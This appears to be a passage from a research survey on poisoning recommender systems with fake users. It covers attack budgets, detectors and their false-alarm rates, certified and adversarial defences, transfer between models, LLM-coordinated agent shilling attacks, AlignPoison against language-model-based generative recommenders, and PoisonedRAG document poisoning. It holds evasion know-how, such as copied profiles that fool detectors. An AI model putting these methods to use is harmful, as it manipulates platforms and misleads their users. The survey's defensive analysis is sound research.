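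This formula is the exact solution to a simpler problem than the bilevel one. It maximises the average score plus a bonus for variety, and only experiments can show whether high scores lead to a successful attack. In the paper's tests, choosing the beginnings of fake histories this way raised the success rate by up to 16.3 percentage points over other methods. But the trigger may matter more than the optimisation. On one set of Amazon products, when fake histories made up 1% of the data and had random beginnings, the target's top-ten appearances after the trigger rose by 43.3 percentage points if the fake histories included the trigger before the target, compared with 0.1 points if they did not. *IndirectAD* (2025) also uses a trigger item to link real users to the target, and reports gains when fake users make up as little as 0.05% of the data.

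Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, object that existing methods can need hours of training before they produce the first fake user. They still define the attacker's goal as a hit ratio after the recommender is trained, with a limit on how unusual the fake users may look, but they treat that training as a black box. A coordinating AI agent directs a group of fake users over several rounds and adjusts their behaviour using the recommendations they receive from the victim system, instead of the responses of a surrogate model.

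This removes the need to predict the result of training, but the attacker needs a recommender that responds to new data between rounds. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) had already criticised attacks based on reinforcement learning because they need regular feedback, which is rarely available. Its attack uses language models to simulate plausible users instead of optimising their profiles.

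## What takes the place of a small perturbation when users are fabricated?

The size of a perturbation measures how far an altered input, such as a photograph, is from its original. A fake user has no original to compare with, because the attacker invents the whole record. Researchers studying attacks on recommenders therefore limit how many fake users the attacker may add and how many items each one may rate. Some also limit how unusual the fake users may look compared with real ones.

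### Counting accounts and ratings

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, let an attacker add at most ρ fake users with at most τ ratings each, and note that this is a form of ℓ0 limit. Formally, the original of each fake user is an empty row, as if the operator's table already contained ρ of them. The attack then fills in at most ρτ entries in those rows and leaves every real user's row unchanged.

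However, the number of entries does not reflect what an attack costs. Twenty fake users with 100 ratings each fill in 2,000 entries, and so do 100 fake users with 20 ratings each. If an account cost $1 and a rating cost one cent, the first attack would cost $40 and the second $120.

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes a limit only on the number of fake accounts, because registering and maintaining them takes resources, and lets each fake user rate every item. In a MovieLens dataset with 1,682 films, one such user adds ratings equal to 1.7% of all the real ratings, while the average real user rated 106 films. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could easily spot such a user. According to Lai and colleagues, many attacks therefore give each fake user no more ratings than the average real user has.

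A common limit on fake accounts is 1% of the number of real users, which for Tang and colleagues meant 131. Reaching that limit can take much more work on some data sets than on others. Those listed in the survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023) range from 943 users to about 8 million, so 1% can mean nine accounts or 80,000.

In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), raising the budget from 0.5% to 2% made the attack stronger on all three data sets. But the attack in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026), which tries to make recommendations less fair, worked best with a medium budget of 20 fake users. It also worked best with 300 interactions per user, about the average in its music data. An attacker who may add up to 50 users can always add only 20, so the decline at larger budgets shows that the algorithm used the extra accounts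 badly.

### The fewest fake users that change a list

The nearest counterpart of the smallest perturbation is the smallest number of fake users that puts the target item in a given person's list. For user u and target item k, it is

m*(u, k) = the smallest m for which some allowed set of m fake users puts k in u's top-K list after training.

This is Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost with each account counted as 1. In the earlier example of fake neighbours, one raised the target's predicted rating to 3.49, two to 3.72 and five to 4.02. The attacker needs two of these fake users if the last item in the user's list has a predicted rating of 3.6, and five if it has 4.0. If it has 4.4 or more, no number is enough. As with images, a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum, since better-designed fake users might do the same with fewer accounts.

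The measure keeps some useful properties of the smallest perturbation. It gives one number per person and lets researchers compare recommenders without choosing a budget in advance.

Let m* be the smallest number of fake users needed to put the target item in a given person's list. The share of people whose m* is at most m is only an upper limit on the hit ratio that m fake users can achieve, because all fake users enter the same table and affect everyone at once. Suppose one fake horror fan would put the target in Ana's list, and one fake comedy fan would put it in Ben's. Both have an m* of 1, but an attacker with one account may reach only one of them. With a classifier, an attacker can perturb each image separately, so the smallest distances for individual images give the robust accuracy at every budget.

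Many recommenders start training from random weights, so the same fake users might succeed in one run and fail in the next. A usable definition would have to fix the starting weights or require success in, say, 90% of runs. The measure also ignores what the fake users look like, so one with 1,682 ratings counts as a smaller attack than two with 50 each.

Attack papers usually report the fixed-budget version instead, which is the hit ratio for a given number of fake users.

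### Looking ordinary without an original

Nguyen and colleagues put appearance into the optimisation problem itself. With R for the table of real users and R̃ for the fake ones, their attacker solves

maximise the target's HR@K among real users after training on R and R̃, subject to S(R̃; R) ≤ ε,

where S measures how anomalous the fake users are relative to real ones. The symbol ε has the same place here as in a fixed-budget attack on a classifier, but it limits the distance from a crowd instead of from one original. A fake user can satisfy it without resembling any particular person. The limit also applies to the fake users as a group, since a profile that looks ordinary once looks suspicious when fifty accounts share it.

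Nguyen and colleagues never compute S. Their coordinating agent relies on several substitutes, including a score for each fake user:

φ = min(1, 0.4e + 0.3h + 0.3o).

Here e is the share of the user's ratings that are extreme, h is 1 if the user clearly rated the target positively, and o is the share of the user's items that at least two other fake users also rated. A fake user with e = 0.25, h = 1 and o = 0.5 scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.55.

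This formula doesn't compare the fake users with real ones, and an operator couldn't calculate it without knowing the target and which accounts are fake. Other signals compare each rating with the item's usual rating, or track whether the platform seems to be ignoring the fake users. These may help the attacker avoid detection, but they don't establish that S is below any particular ε. By contrast, someone attacking an image classifier can check the limit exactly by measuring δ.

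### What gives fake users away

*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) reports that the first detectors calculated statistics for each user separately, such as how many ratings the user gave and how far those ratings were from each item's average. Attackers could evade these detectors by matching the statistics of real users. Later detectors looked for groups of users with suspiciously similar records, then for unusual patterns in the network that links users to items. Timing is another signal, because the accounts in one campaign often act in a burst.

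Overall accuracy is a poor signal of how much fake users change recommendations. *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that fake users hardly changed the standard accuracy measures but changed the recommendation lists a great deal. Lists from before and after the fake users were added shared about half their items on MovieLens and almost none on data from the location service Foursquare.

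#### Clusters that only some models reveal

Tang and colleagues examined whether optimised fake users are easier to hide than the older kind, which click the target item and random others. They first compared the popularity of the items each kind clicked with the popularity of the items 500 real users chose. The older kind differed clearly from the real users, while the optimised fake users almost matched them.

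Tang and colleagues then projected the latent space of recommenders, the vectors that represent their users, onto two dimensions and plotted it. The random fake users formed a cluster. The optimised ones did not stand out in the latent space of WRMF, the type of model used to prepare them, but they did in that of Mult-VAE, a neural network recommender. Tang and colleagues suggest that once an operator has identified a few fake users, it should also suspect the users near them in such a space.

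This evidence comes from plots for popular target items and includes no detection or false-alarm rates. But it suggests that an operator should use more than one model to examine users, since the attacker may not have prepared for all of them.

#### Detection and false-alarm rates

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also takes into account what the items are about. Its detector first flags users who closely resemble another user or choose many unpopular items. A small language model then uses the titles and descriptions of each suspect's items to assess whether a real person would have chosen them. The table gives averages over six attacks, each with 1% as many fake users as real ones.

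| Detector | Main signal | Fake users found, films | Real users flagged, films | Fake users found, clothing | Real users flagged, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | unusual position after reducing dimensions | 21% | 16.8% | 26% | 31.7% |
| GAGE | clusters in a network of users | 40% | 24.9% | 89% | 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA | groups acting together | 59% | 10.1% | 65% | 7.7% |
| CBS | suspicion spread from one user to others | 95% | 1.6% | 77% | 1.8% |
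| Llama-3-70B | meaning of the items | 93% | 0.7% | 92% | 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | meaning of the items | 100% | 0.07% | 99.7% | 0.5% |

Even a small false-alarm rate matters because real users far outnumber fake ones. The film data has 6,040 real users, and the attacker adds 60 fake ones. CBS finds 57 of the fake users but also flags about 96 real ones, so most of the accounts it flags are real. SemanticShield flags about four real users.

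Li, Zhou and colleagues trained their language model on labelled fake users from the same six attacks. The model also detected at least 96.7% of the fake users from two attacks not in its training data. However, none of the eight attacks was designed to evade this detector.

A detector that works well against some attacks can be useless against a new one. *AlignPoison* tests its attack on generative recommenders against a 2015 detector that spreads suspicion between users, as CBS does. With the threshold set to flag 1% of real users, the detector found between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, while flagging accounts at random would have found 1%. The comparison with the table is loose, because the recommenders and data also differ. But the survey *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers have not yet systematically matched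 defences to the characteristics of attacks.

Swarup and colleagues built a detector, TH-GNN, for fake users whose ratings and reviews come from a language model. It uses the network of users and items, the text of reviews and the timing of activity. On these profiles it reached an average F1 of 0.825, a score that combines the share of fake users found with the share of flagged users who are fake. It flagged fewer than 4.5% of real users, while other detectors flagged 6.8% to 12.5%.

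The 4.5% upper limit on the false-alarm rate shows little about how well the detector works when fake users are rare. At the lowest rate Swarup and colleagues tested, five fake users per 1,000 real ones, flagging 4.5% of real users would mean 45 false alarms. Even if the detector found all five fake users, its F1 would be only 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 45) = 0.18. Either the true false-alarm rate was far below 4.5%, or the test data contained a larger share of fake users. Swarup and colleagues also report a lead of 10.9 points over SemanticShield, which they describe as a detector that compares the text of users' reviews. The published SemanticShield uses item descriptions instead, so they may have tested against a different detector.

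#### A fake user with an original

Three months later, the same researchers questioned whether a single detection score can be trusted. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) tests fake users that do have an original, because each copies a real person's complete record and adds one to three target items. Measured from that record, the perturbation is only the added items.

A detector's AUROC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors that examined a recommender's latent space scored between 0.936 and 1.000 on older kinds of fake user, but only 0.48 to 0.51 on the copies in MovieLens data. Their scores fell less on Amazon ratings of musical instruments, and least on DVD ratings.

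The recommender, LightGCN, builds its vectors from the items people chose and ignores their ratings. It also mixes each user's vector with those of related users and items, which brings a copy closer to its original. The average distance between the two was 1.98, compared with 3.09 without the mixing. Swarup and colleagues prove that if a representation removes the differences between real and fake users, no detector that relies on it can beat guessing.

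A much simpler check found the copies by measuring each user's largest overlap with any other user. Overlap is the number of items two users share divided by the number of distinct items they have between them. A copy of a 50-item record with two additions has an overlap of 50/52, or 0.96, with the original. The check reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, including on MovieLens, but its average precision was only 0.50 to 0.57, so it would still produce many false alarms.

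A copied user that stays close to the original is therefore easier to catch, because the original is in the same table. The check would probably fail if the attacker copied users from another website, as the earlier CopyAttack does.

### Guarantees from many small recommenders

Detectors can fail against new attacks. Jia and colleagues wanted a guarantee against every set of ratings from a limited number of fake users. They call a recommender (e, r)-provably robust for a user if at least r items from a chosen set stay in that user's top-N list, whatever e fake users do. The chosen set can be the list the user would get without an attack, or the items the user is known to like.

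Their method, PORE, turns any recommender into one with such a guarantee:

- Choose s users at random and train a recommender on their records alone.
- Let it vote for one or more items for each user in the sample.
- Repeat this many times, then give each user the N items with the most votes.

Fake users can influence only the recommenders whose samples include them. Suppose there are four real users and each sample contains two people. One of them, Ana, shares a sample with each of the other three, and all three resulting recommenders vote for film A. A fake user adds one more sample containing Ana, and the resulting recommender might vote for film B. Film A would still win by 3 votes to 1. With two fake users it would win by 3 to 2, but three could force a tie.

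With n real users and one vote per recommender, film A is certain to stay ahead of film B if

votes for A > votes for B + C(n + e − 1, s − 1) − C(n − 1, s − 1),

where the votes come from all samples without fake users, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The difference between the last two terms is the number of samples that contain both Ana and at least one fake user. In the example it equals e. For longer lists, PORE obtains a stronger guarantee from the fact that the attacker has to divide these votes among all the items that need to rise.

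The guarantee weakens quickly as fake users are added. With 943 real users and samples of 200 users, 79% of samples contain no fake users if one has been added, 49% if three have, and 9% if ten have. Smaller samples would include fewer fake users but give each recommender less data to learn from.

Training a recommender on every possible sample is impossible, so Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 and estimated the votes from those. Their guarantees hold for all users at once with 99.9% confidence. Voting had little effect on accuracy. With an item-item method on the smaller MovieLens collection, each list of ten contained an average of 3.33 films the user had rated, compared with 3.31 for a single recommender. On a larger collection, voting lowered the average from 2.70 to 2.63. The main drawback is the computation needed to train so many models.

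#### How much the guarantee covers

Lai and colleagues improved on PORE by also limiting the number of ratings per fake user. Their method deletes users and individual ratings at random before training. At a deletion probability of 90%, deleting ratings individually would remove all 100 ratings from ten fake users only about 0.003% of the time, while deleting whole users would remove all ten 35% of the time. The certified radius for image classifiers comes from a similar vote.

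The table gives the average number of correct films in each list of ten on the smaller MovieLens collection. A correct film is one the user had rated but the researchers kept out of training. The figures for three or more fake users are guaranteed minimums.

| Fake users | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORE | 2.03 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Lai and colleagues, at most 10 ratings per fake user | 2.09 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

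Ten fake users are about 1% of the number of real users, the usual share in attack papers. With that many, both guarantees cover less than a tenth of the original accuracy. These are limits on the worst case, so a real attack might do much less damage. The figures for no fake users are lower than those of Jia and colleagues partly because Lai and colleagues kept fewer films out of training, which left fewer correct answers to find.

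A guarantee of accuracy also gives little protection against an attacker who wants to promote one item. In tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, six such attacks lowered the recommender's ordinary HR@50 on film data only from 34.7% to 34.3%. Jia and colleagues left these attacks for future work. An operator would need an upper limit on the number of real users who see the target item.

PORE's guarantee gives a lower bound on m* only when all ten items in a person's original list are certain to stay with e fake users. The target then has no place to enter, so m* must be greater than e. If only seven are certain to stay, the target might take one of the other three places.

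Guarantees can be much tighter when the attacker alters something that already exists. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) studies creators who change the cover or title of a new item to get more recommendations. In its main setting, the certified limit on their gain was only 1.4 times the gain from the strongest attack found.

### Training a recommender to resist fake users

Adversarial training for recommenders brings the small perturbation back in another form. Fake users do their damage by shifting the vectors of users and items, so the defender shifts these vectors deliberately during training. The problem is to

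choose θ to minimise the maximum of loss(θ + Δ) over all shifts with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ contains the vectors. The defender does not need to know what the fake users will look like.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) shows theoretically that, in a simplified recommender, a round of adversarial training after ordinary training gives a lower error than another ordinary round. The paper extends the analysis to data with fake users.

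But a small ε may not cover the shift that fake users cause. In the first section's matrix factorisation example, a single rating moved a film's vector by 0.24, so training against shifts of up to 0.1 would not have covered even that one update. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) argues that training with small shifts of the same size for every user gives too little protection to those who are easiest to influence. Larger shifts for everyone could make recommendations worse for people who do not need the protection, so the paper proposes adjusting the defence to each user's vulnerability.

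Xu, Wu and Lian (2023), in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, argue that adversarial training is a weak defence against poisoning because it was designed for test-time attacks. Their method briefly retrains the recommender on similar training records just before each recommendation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, argue that both main types of defence have drawbacks: filtering out suspicious data inevitably removes some real records, and robust training makes it hard to combine resistance to attacks with good recommendations for ordinary users. They instead train three models that improve one another's data, and report greater robustness on three real data sets.

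Both groups were arguing for their own methods, and their experiments cover only the attacks they tried. Jia and colleagues make the same objection to all such defences, because an attacker who knows how the recommender was trained can design fake users to overcome them.

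## How well do fake users work against recommenders the attacker cannot see?

Attackers usually have to design fake users using a surrogate model and hope that the real recommender learns the same thing from them. In published experiments it usually does to some extent, but the size of the effect varies widely with the type of recommender, the target item and the number of items competing for a place in the list.

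### Why transfer is harder than with images

An altered image transfers if a second network, whose weights are already fixed, also misclassifies it. A fake user has to change the second model's weights, so the surrogate must resemble the victim in how it learns as well as in how it predicts. Even if the attacker guesses the right type of model, the operator may start training from different random weights or use records the attacker has never seen.

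The same fake users can have opposite effects on two recommenders. For example, Lam and Riedl's random nuke attack demoted its targets under the user-user method but promoted them under the item-item method.

Attackers also get less feedback from a recommender than from an image classifier, where they can often submit an altered image and see the label at once. After adding fake users, they have to wait until the operator retrains, and then they see only the recommendations shown to accounts they control. If the target does not appear there, they cannot tell whether the operator removed the fake users, has not retrained yet, or trained a model that learned something else from them.

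### A test on six kinds of recommender

In 2020, Tang and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between recommenders, using check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing service. After they removed users and places with fewer than 15 check-ins, about 13,100 users and 14,000 places remained. Each attack produced 131 fake users, and the researchers trained every victim recommender from scratch on the real and fake records together. They promoted five places at a time and counted a hit if at least one appeared in a user's top 50, so the hit ratios are higher than they would be for a single place.

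The table shows the attack that transferred best. Tang and colleagues prepared it on WRMF, their matrix factorisation model for clicks, and unrolled the last 10% of training steps. Popular places are the top 5% by number of check-ins, and rare places are the bottom half.

| Victim | Popular targets, HR@50 before | After | Rare targets, HR@50 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 10.1% | 14.1% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
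| Item autoencoder | 10.4% | 12.7% | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 11.8% | 12.5% | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| Mult-VAE (neural network) | 9.6% | 16.8% | 0.25% | 1.1% |
| Collaborative metric learning | 11.6% | 16.0% | 0.19% | 1.7% |
| Item-item neighbour method | 15.0% | 25.5% | 0.69% | 1.9% |

The attack worked better on some other recommenders than on WRMF, the surrogate model it was prepared on. For popular targets, the hit ratio rose by 3.9 percentage points on WRMF, 7.3 on Mult-VAE and 10.6 on the item-item method. It rose by 0.8 on neural collaborative filtering, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. Some recommenders are evidently easier to manipulate than others, regardless of how closely they resemble the surrogate.

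Resemblance between the victim and the model used to prepare the attack still mattered when Tang and colleagues compared different attacks on the same victim. WRMF and the item autoencoder were each most vulnerable to attacks prepared on their own type. One version of the autoencoder attack also worked well on Mult-VAE, possibly because Mult-VAE is an autoencoder too. Every attack except the one in the table was much weaker against the item-item method, which has no trained vectors. Collaborative metric learning scores an item by how close its vector is to the user's, instead of by the product of the two vectors, but this difference hardly affected transfer.

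An attack that computed the gradient with Li and colleagues' shortcut on matrix factorisation, instead of unrolling the training, did much worse on most victims. Fake users who clicked the targets and random other places sometimes succeeded, but their results varied a lot between victims.

### Are rare items harder to promote?

The final hit ratio of rare targets stayed below 2% on every victim model. Tang and colleagues conclude that rare items are much harder to promote, perhaps because their vectors lie farther from those of real users. But rare targets had the larger relative rise. On WRMF, their hit ratio rose about 37-fold, compared with 1.4-fold for popular targets. On neural collaborative filtering, rare targets gained more even in percentage points, 1.6 compared with 0.8.

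The attack on WRMF increased the number of users who were recommended rare targets from about 7 to 240, and popular targets from about 1,330 to 1,840. If the recommender had filled each top 50 with random places, at least one of the five targets would have appeared in 1.8% of lists, so the attack took rare places from almost never being recommended to about the level of chance.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) reported more worrying results for unpopular items. They attacked a neural recommender with fake users equal to 5% of the real ones. On music data from Last.fm, HR@10 rose from 0.24% to 2.43% for randomly chosen targets, and from 0.03% to 1.61% for unpopular ones. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, unpopular targets finished higher than random ones, at 2.1% compared with 1.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that this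 is because an unpopular item has fewer similar items competing with it for a place in the list.

"Rare" also means different things in the two papers. Huang and colleagues' unpopular MovieLens films had fewer than six ratings, whereas Tang and colleagues had already removed every place with fewer than 15 check-ins. An item with almost no genuine records is probably easier to manipulate, as in Lam and Riedl's experiment, because it has little real data to outweigh the fake data.

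#### How much the attacker has to know

Huang and colleagues also varied the attacker's knowledge. When the attacker did not know how many layers the victim's network had, the hit ratio for random MovieLens targets was 1.50%, compared with 1.51% with full knowledge. On a larger MovieLens collection, an attacker who could see only 30% of the ratings reached 0.92%, compared with 0.99% for one who could see them all. These were mild tests of transfer, because the victim was still the same kind of network trained on the same kind of data.

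Another of their experiments helps explain why fake users transfer at all. Normally every fake user rates the target. When the researchers dropped this rule and let each attack choose all the items, their own attack's hit ratio fell from 1.5% to 0.64%, and three simpler attacks had almost no effect. Much of an attack's strength thus comes from directly showing the recommender that people who like certain items also like the target, a pattern any collaborative recommender learns from. The choice of filler items adds to this and is the part that depends on the surrogate.

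### An attack designed to transfer

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, from April 2026, first measures how much less effective an attack is when the victim differs from the surrogate. On MovieLens data, Tang and colleagues' method raised HR@10 by 32% when the surrogate and victim were both WRMF, but by only 16% to 22% when the victim was one of three other recommenders. To reduce this gap, the paper adds the step described earlier, which shifts the surrogate's weights in the direction that most weakens the attack before computing the gradient.

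The tests use three public data sets and add one fake user for every 100 real users. Each fake user clicks no more items than the average real user. The table shows the share of MovieLens users who saw at least one of five target items in their top 20 recommendations, averaged over ten runs. BPR is matrix factorisation trained to rank clicked items above others, and the last three recommenders use the network of links between users and items.

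| Victim | No attack | Tang and colleagues' method | With the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| BPR | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| SGL | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| SimGCL | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The extra step roughly tripled the gain on BPR and LightGCN but increased it by less than a third on WRMF. This is the pattern to expect if the step makes the fake users less dependent on the surrogate. The step also improved four other gradient attacks on all three data sets.

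However, the paper's results on Gowalla do not fit its diagnosis. Tang and colleagues' method raised the hit ratio there by 13% on WRMF, the same type of model as the surrogate, but by about two thirds on LightGCN and SGL. Attacks do not always weaken when the victim differs from the surrogate, so the extra step may also help for other reasons.

The paper also offers a proof that the attack should transfer, assuming the victim's user and item vectors are close to the surrogate's. But two recommenders can make identical predictions with very different vectors. For example, a user vector of (1.5, −0.5) and an item vector of (2, 1) give a score of 2.5, and so do (−1.5, 0.5) and (−2, −1). Training from a different random start could produce either pair, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

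A more complex surrogate did not transfer better. Tang and colleagues' attack was stronger against LightGCN when prepared on LightGCN instead of WRMF (5.3% versus 4.9%), but weaker against WRMF (7.0% versus 7.4%) and BPR (3.1% versus 3.3%). The results for SimGCL need caution, because SimGCL's hit ratio without an attack is 1.5% in one of the paper's comparisons and 2.4% in another on the same data.

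#### The effect shrinks in a large catalogue

The next table converts the hit ratios for LightGCN and the improved version of Tang and colleagues' attack into numbers of people, which shows how much the result depends on the data.

| Data | Real users | Items | Fake users | Additional real users who saw a target | Per fake user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 6,014 | 3,232 | 60 | 135 | 2.3 |
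| Gowalla | 13,149 | 14,007 | 131 | 150 | 1.1 |
| Amazon books | 52,643 | 91,599 | 526 | 16 | 0.03 |

On the book data, 526 fake accounts got a target item recommended to 16 more people. The most that any attack achieved against any victim recommender on that data set was about 48 people. When there are more items, each one has more competitors for the 20 recommendation places. The paper gives the same reason for why larger budgets helped less on Gowalla than on MovieLens. A shop with millions of products could be even harder to manipulate, although an attacker might accept a small audience if each sale is valuable.

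The paper also tests three defences on the MovieLens data. One removes suspected fake users, and the other two make training more robust. None of them stopped the improved attack on LightGCN, but they lowered HR@10 from 2.6% to between 2.2% and 2.5%.

### Learning from the victim's own answers

An attacker can query the victim recommender instead of guessing what it looks like. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, from February 2026, applies this approach to recommenders that predict a person's next item. The attacker starts an invented history with a random item, asks for recommendations, adds one of them to the history and repeats. A surrogate model then learns to reproduce the victim's lists, with more weight on the top ranks. With the paper's settings, the first rank counts about 1.6 times as much as the tenth.

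The quality of the copy depended on the data. On records from the games platform Steam, the best copy matched 78% of its victim's top-ten items. On Amazon beauty products, where the average user had only nine records, agreement fell as low as 36%.

The paper reports attack success rates of 93% to 98% against the hidden victims, but these figures do not measure how well fake users work. The attack adds items to existing users' histories to change what an already trained recommender shows them. This is a test-time attack, although the paper calls it poisoning, and the paper reports no results for a recommender retrained on the altered histories. The relevant part for fake-user attacks is the copying method, which could give the attacker a better surrogate.

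In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues used the victim's answers to direct the fake users themselves. In each round, their coordinating agent assigns each account to promote the target, behave normally or stay inactive. They tested the attack on six public data sets and trained the final victims from scratch on all the real and fake records. The table gives HR@10 for unpopular targets.

| Data and victim | No attack | Best earlier attack | Coordinated agents |
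|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (100,000 ratings), matrix factorisation | 0.18% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| MovieLens (1 million ratings), neural collaborative filtering | 0.08% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Amazon, matrix factorisation | 0.04% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Netflix, matrix factorisation | 0.06% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The attacks in each comparison used the same number of fake users, but the paper does not state that number for these results. In a separate test, the hit ratio kept rising as the number of fake users increased from 0.5% to 3% of the number of real users.

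Coordination may explain only part of the lead. The two strongest earlier attacks also use language models, and in another comparison Nguyen and colleagues ran all three attacks with the same model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the coordinated attack reached 4.2%, compared with 3.5% and 3.4% for the others. With the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 2.2%, 1.9% and 1.8%. These leads of about a fifth are much smaller than the nearly threefold lead in the table, although this comparison and the table may use different data or targets.

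The attack runs for 18 rounds, which took about 24 minutes in the experiments. On a platform that retrains once a day, it would take 18 days, giving the operator more time to notice the fake accounts.

### Recommenders that generate the next item

A generative recommender predicts the next item by generating the item's code one piece at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence word by word. The code usually comes from the item's description or pictures. If the three pieces of a code have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the pieces before it, the item's probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The recommender keeps several promising codes as it generates, then shows the items whose codes are most probable.

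Such a model learns which items tend to follow which. Zhang and colleagues exploited this in October 2026 with AlignPoison, the attack that puts the target right after a popular trigger item. They drew the targets from the least popular 20% of items and the triggers from the 20 most popular. In one example, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target a metal hose clamp. Before the attack, the clamp was not among the first 50 recommendations for someone who had just chosen the caliper, but after retraining it ranked first.

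The victim recommenders used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and were trained on Amazon product data or MicroLens short-video data. The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the target's top-ten hit ratio, compared with the best of four simpler ways of choosing the items before the trigger.

| Data | AlignPoison, 0.5% fake histories | Best alternative | AlignPoison, 1% fake histories | Best alternative |
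|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 36.7 | 22.7 | 52.4 | 43.9 |
| Office products | 21.5 | 15.0 | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| Short videos | 23.2 | 11.3 | 23.0 | 9.8 |

These gains are much larger than the earlier ones, but Zhang and colleagues measured them only on histories they had cut to end with the trigger. If 2% of visitors had just clicked the trigger, a gain of 52.4 points among them would raise the hit ratio across all visitors by about one point. The attacker may still prefer this narrow audience, for example to reach people who have just looked at a competing product.

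Doubling the number of fake histories did not help on the video data. On office products, it made the simplest alternative, placing random items before the trigger, almost as effective as AlignPoison. Choosing items carefully therefore matters most when the attacker can add only a few histories.

An attacker using AlignPoison queries the victim itself before the attack, so the method needs no surrogate and avoids the usual problem of transfer. On the video data, 100 queries gave a gain of 22.5 points, close to the full 23.2. Against a victim built on another small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, the gain was 18.7 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker needs enough access to send these queries, which an operator could restrict.

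### From public data to live platforms

None of the four attack papers from 2026 reports a test on a live service, and their test conditions mostly favour the attacker by comparison. In the three papers that test fake users, the victim recommender usually learns from fake accounts as readily as from real ones, whereas a live operator could ignore new accounts or give them less weight. The usual budget of 1% would also require a million fake accounts on a platform with 100 million users. Other differences could help or hinder the attacker. For example, a recommender that gives more weight to recent clicks might respond to fake users sooner, but their influence might also fade sooner.

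Nguyen and colleagues say that websites increasingly let AI agents rate items, post reviews and buy products for people, and warn that attackers could recruit such agents. They do not document an actual campaign.

Evidence of fake ratings on a live service would not by itself show that the recommender had changed. Fake five-star reviews can mislead shoppers who read them even if the recommender ignores them, so the link between ratings and revenue that Tang and colleagues cite as a motive does not show that any recommendations changed. If misled shoppers then buy the product, their genuine purchases enter the training data, and the recommender may start to promote it without learning directly from the fake accounts.

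An operator could separate these effects by training one model with the suspected accounts and another without them, then comparing what real users would see. To measure the whole effect, the operator would also have to account for genuine purchases that the fake reviews caused. Outsiders can only watch the recommendations their own test accounts receive, and those recommendations may also change because of advertising, a new algorithm or a real rise in popularity.

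Researchers have changed recommendations on live services without using fake accounts. According to Huang and colleagues, Xing and colleagues showed in 2013 that YouTube, Amazon and Google were all vulnerable to an attack that secretly adds activity to a person's own history through their web browser. Because this attack changes only what the service recommends to that person, it does not show that fake accounts can change what the service recommends to everyone else.

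## Which other attacks alter existing records, and which add new ones?

Altering a photograph and registering fake users differ in two ways. Altering a photograph edits an existing record, which is then given to a trained model. Fake users are new records with no original, and they take effect only when the model trains on them. These two differences are independent, though discussions of attacks often merge them, and attacks exist for all four combinations.

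| | Editing an existing record | Adding a new record |
|---|---|---|
| Test time | changing a photograph slightly before a trained classifier labels it | writing posts for a finished recommender to rank |
| Training time | slipping items into real users' histories before the recommender trains | registering fake users before the recommender trains |

A norm can measure the change to an edited record by comparing it with the original, but an added record has no original. The attacker faces a bilevel problem only if the attack happens before training. Inserting items into real users' histories before training therefore combines a small perturbation with a bilevel problem, while writing new posts for a trained recommender involves neither.

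Some language models look up documents in a database before they answer, which gives attackers another way to add records at test time. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that one such attack, PoisonedRAG, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per question and no change to the model's weights.

### Altering a product photograph

Some recommenders use an item's photograph as well as its clicks, which helps with products that nobody has clicked yet. A neural network turns the photograph into a list of features, and the recommender multiplies these by a vector representing each user's visual taste. The seller uploads the photograph, so a dishonest seller can perturb it the way an attacker perturbs a classifier's input.

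Suppose a photograph has the features (0.4, 0.6). It adds 0.1 to the score for a user with the taste vector (1, −0.5), and 0.44 for a user with (0.8, 0.2). If small changes to the pixels move the features to (0.7, 0.4), these contributions rise to 0.5 and 0.64. For a user with (−1, 0.5), the contribution falls from −0.1 to −0.5.

Unlike an edit to one person's history, an edited photograph can change everyone's recommendations without any retraining, because all users share the item's record.

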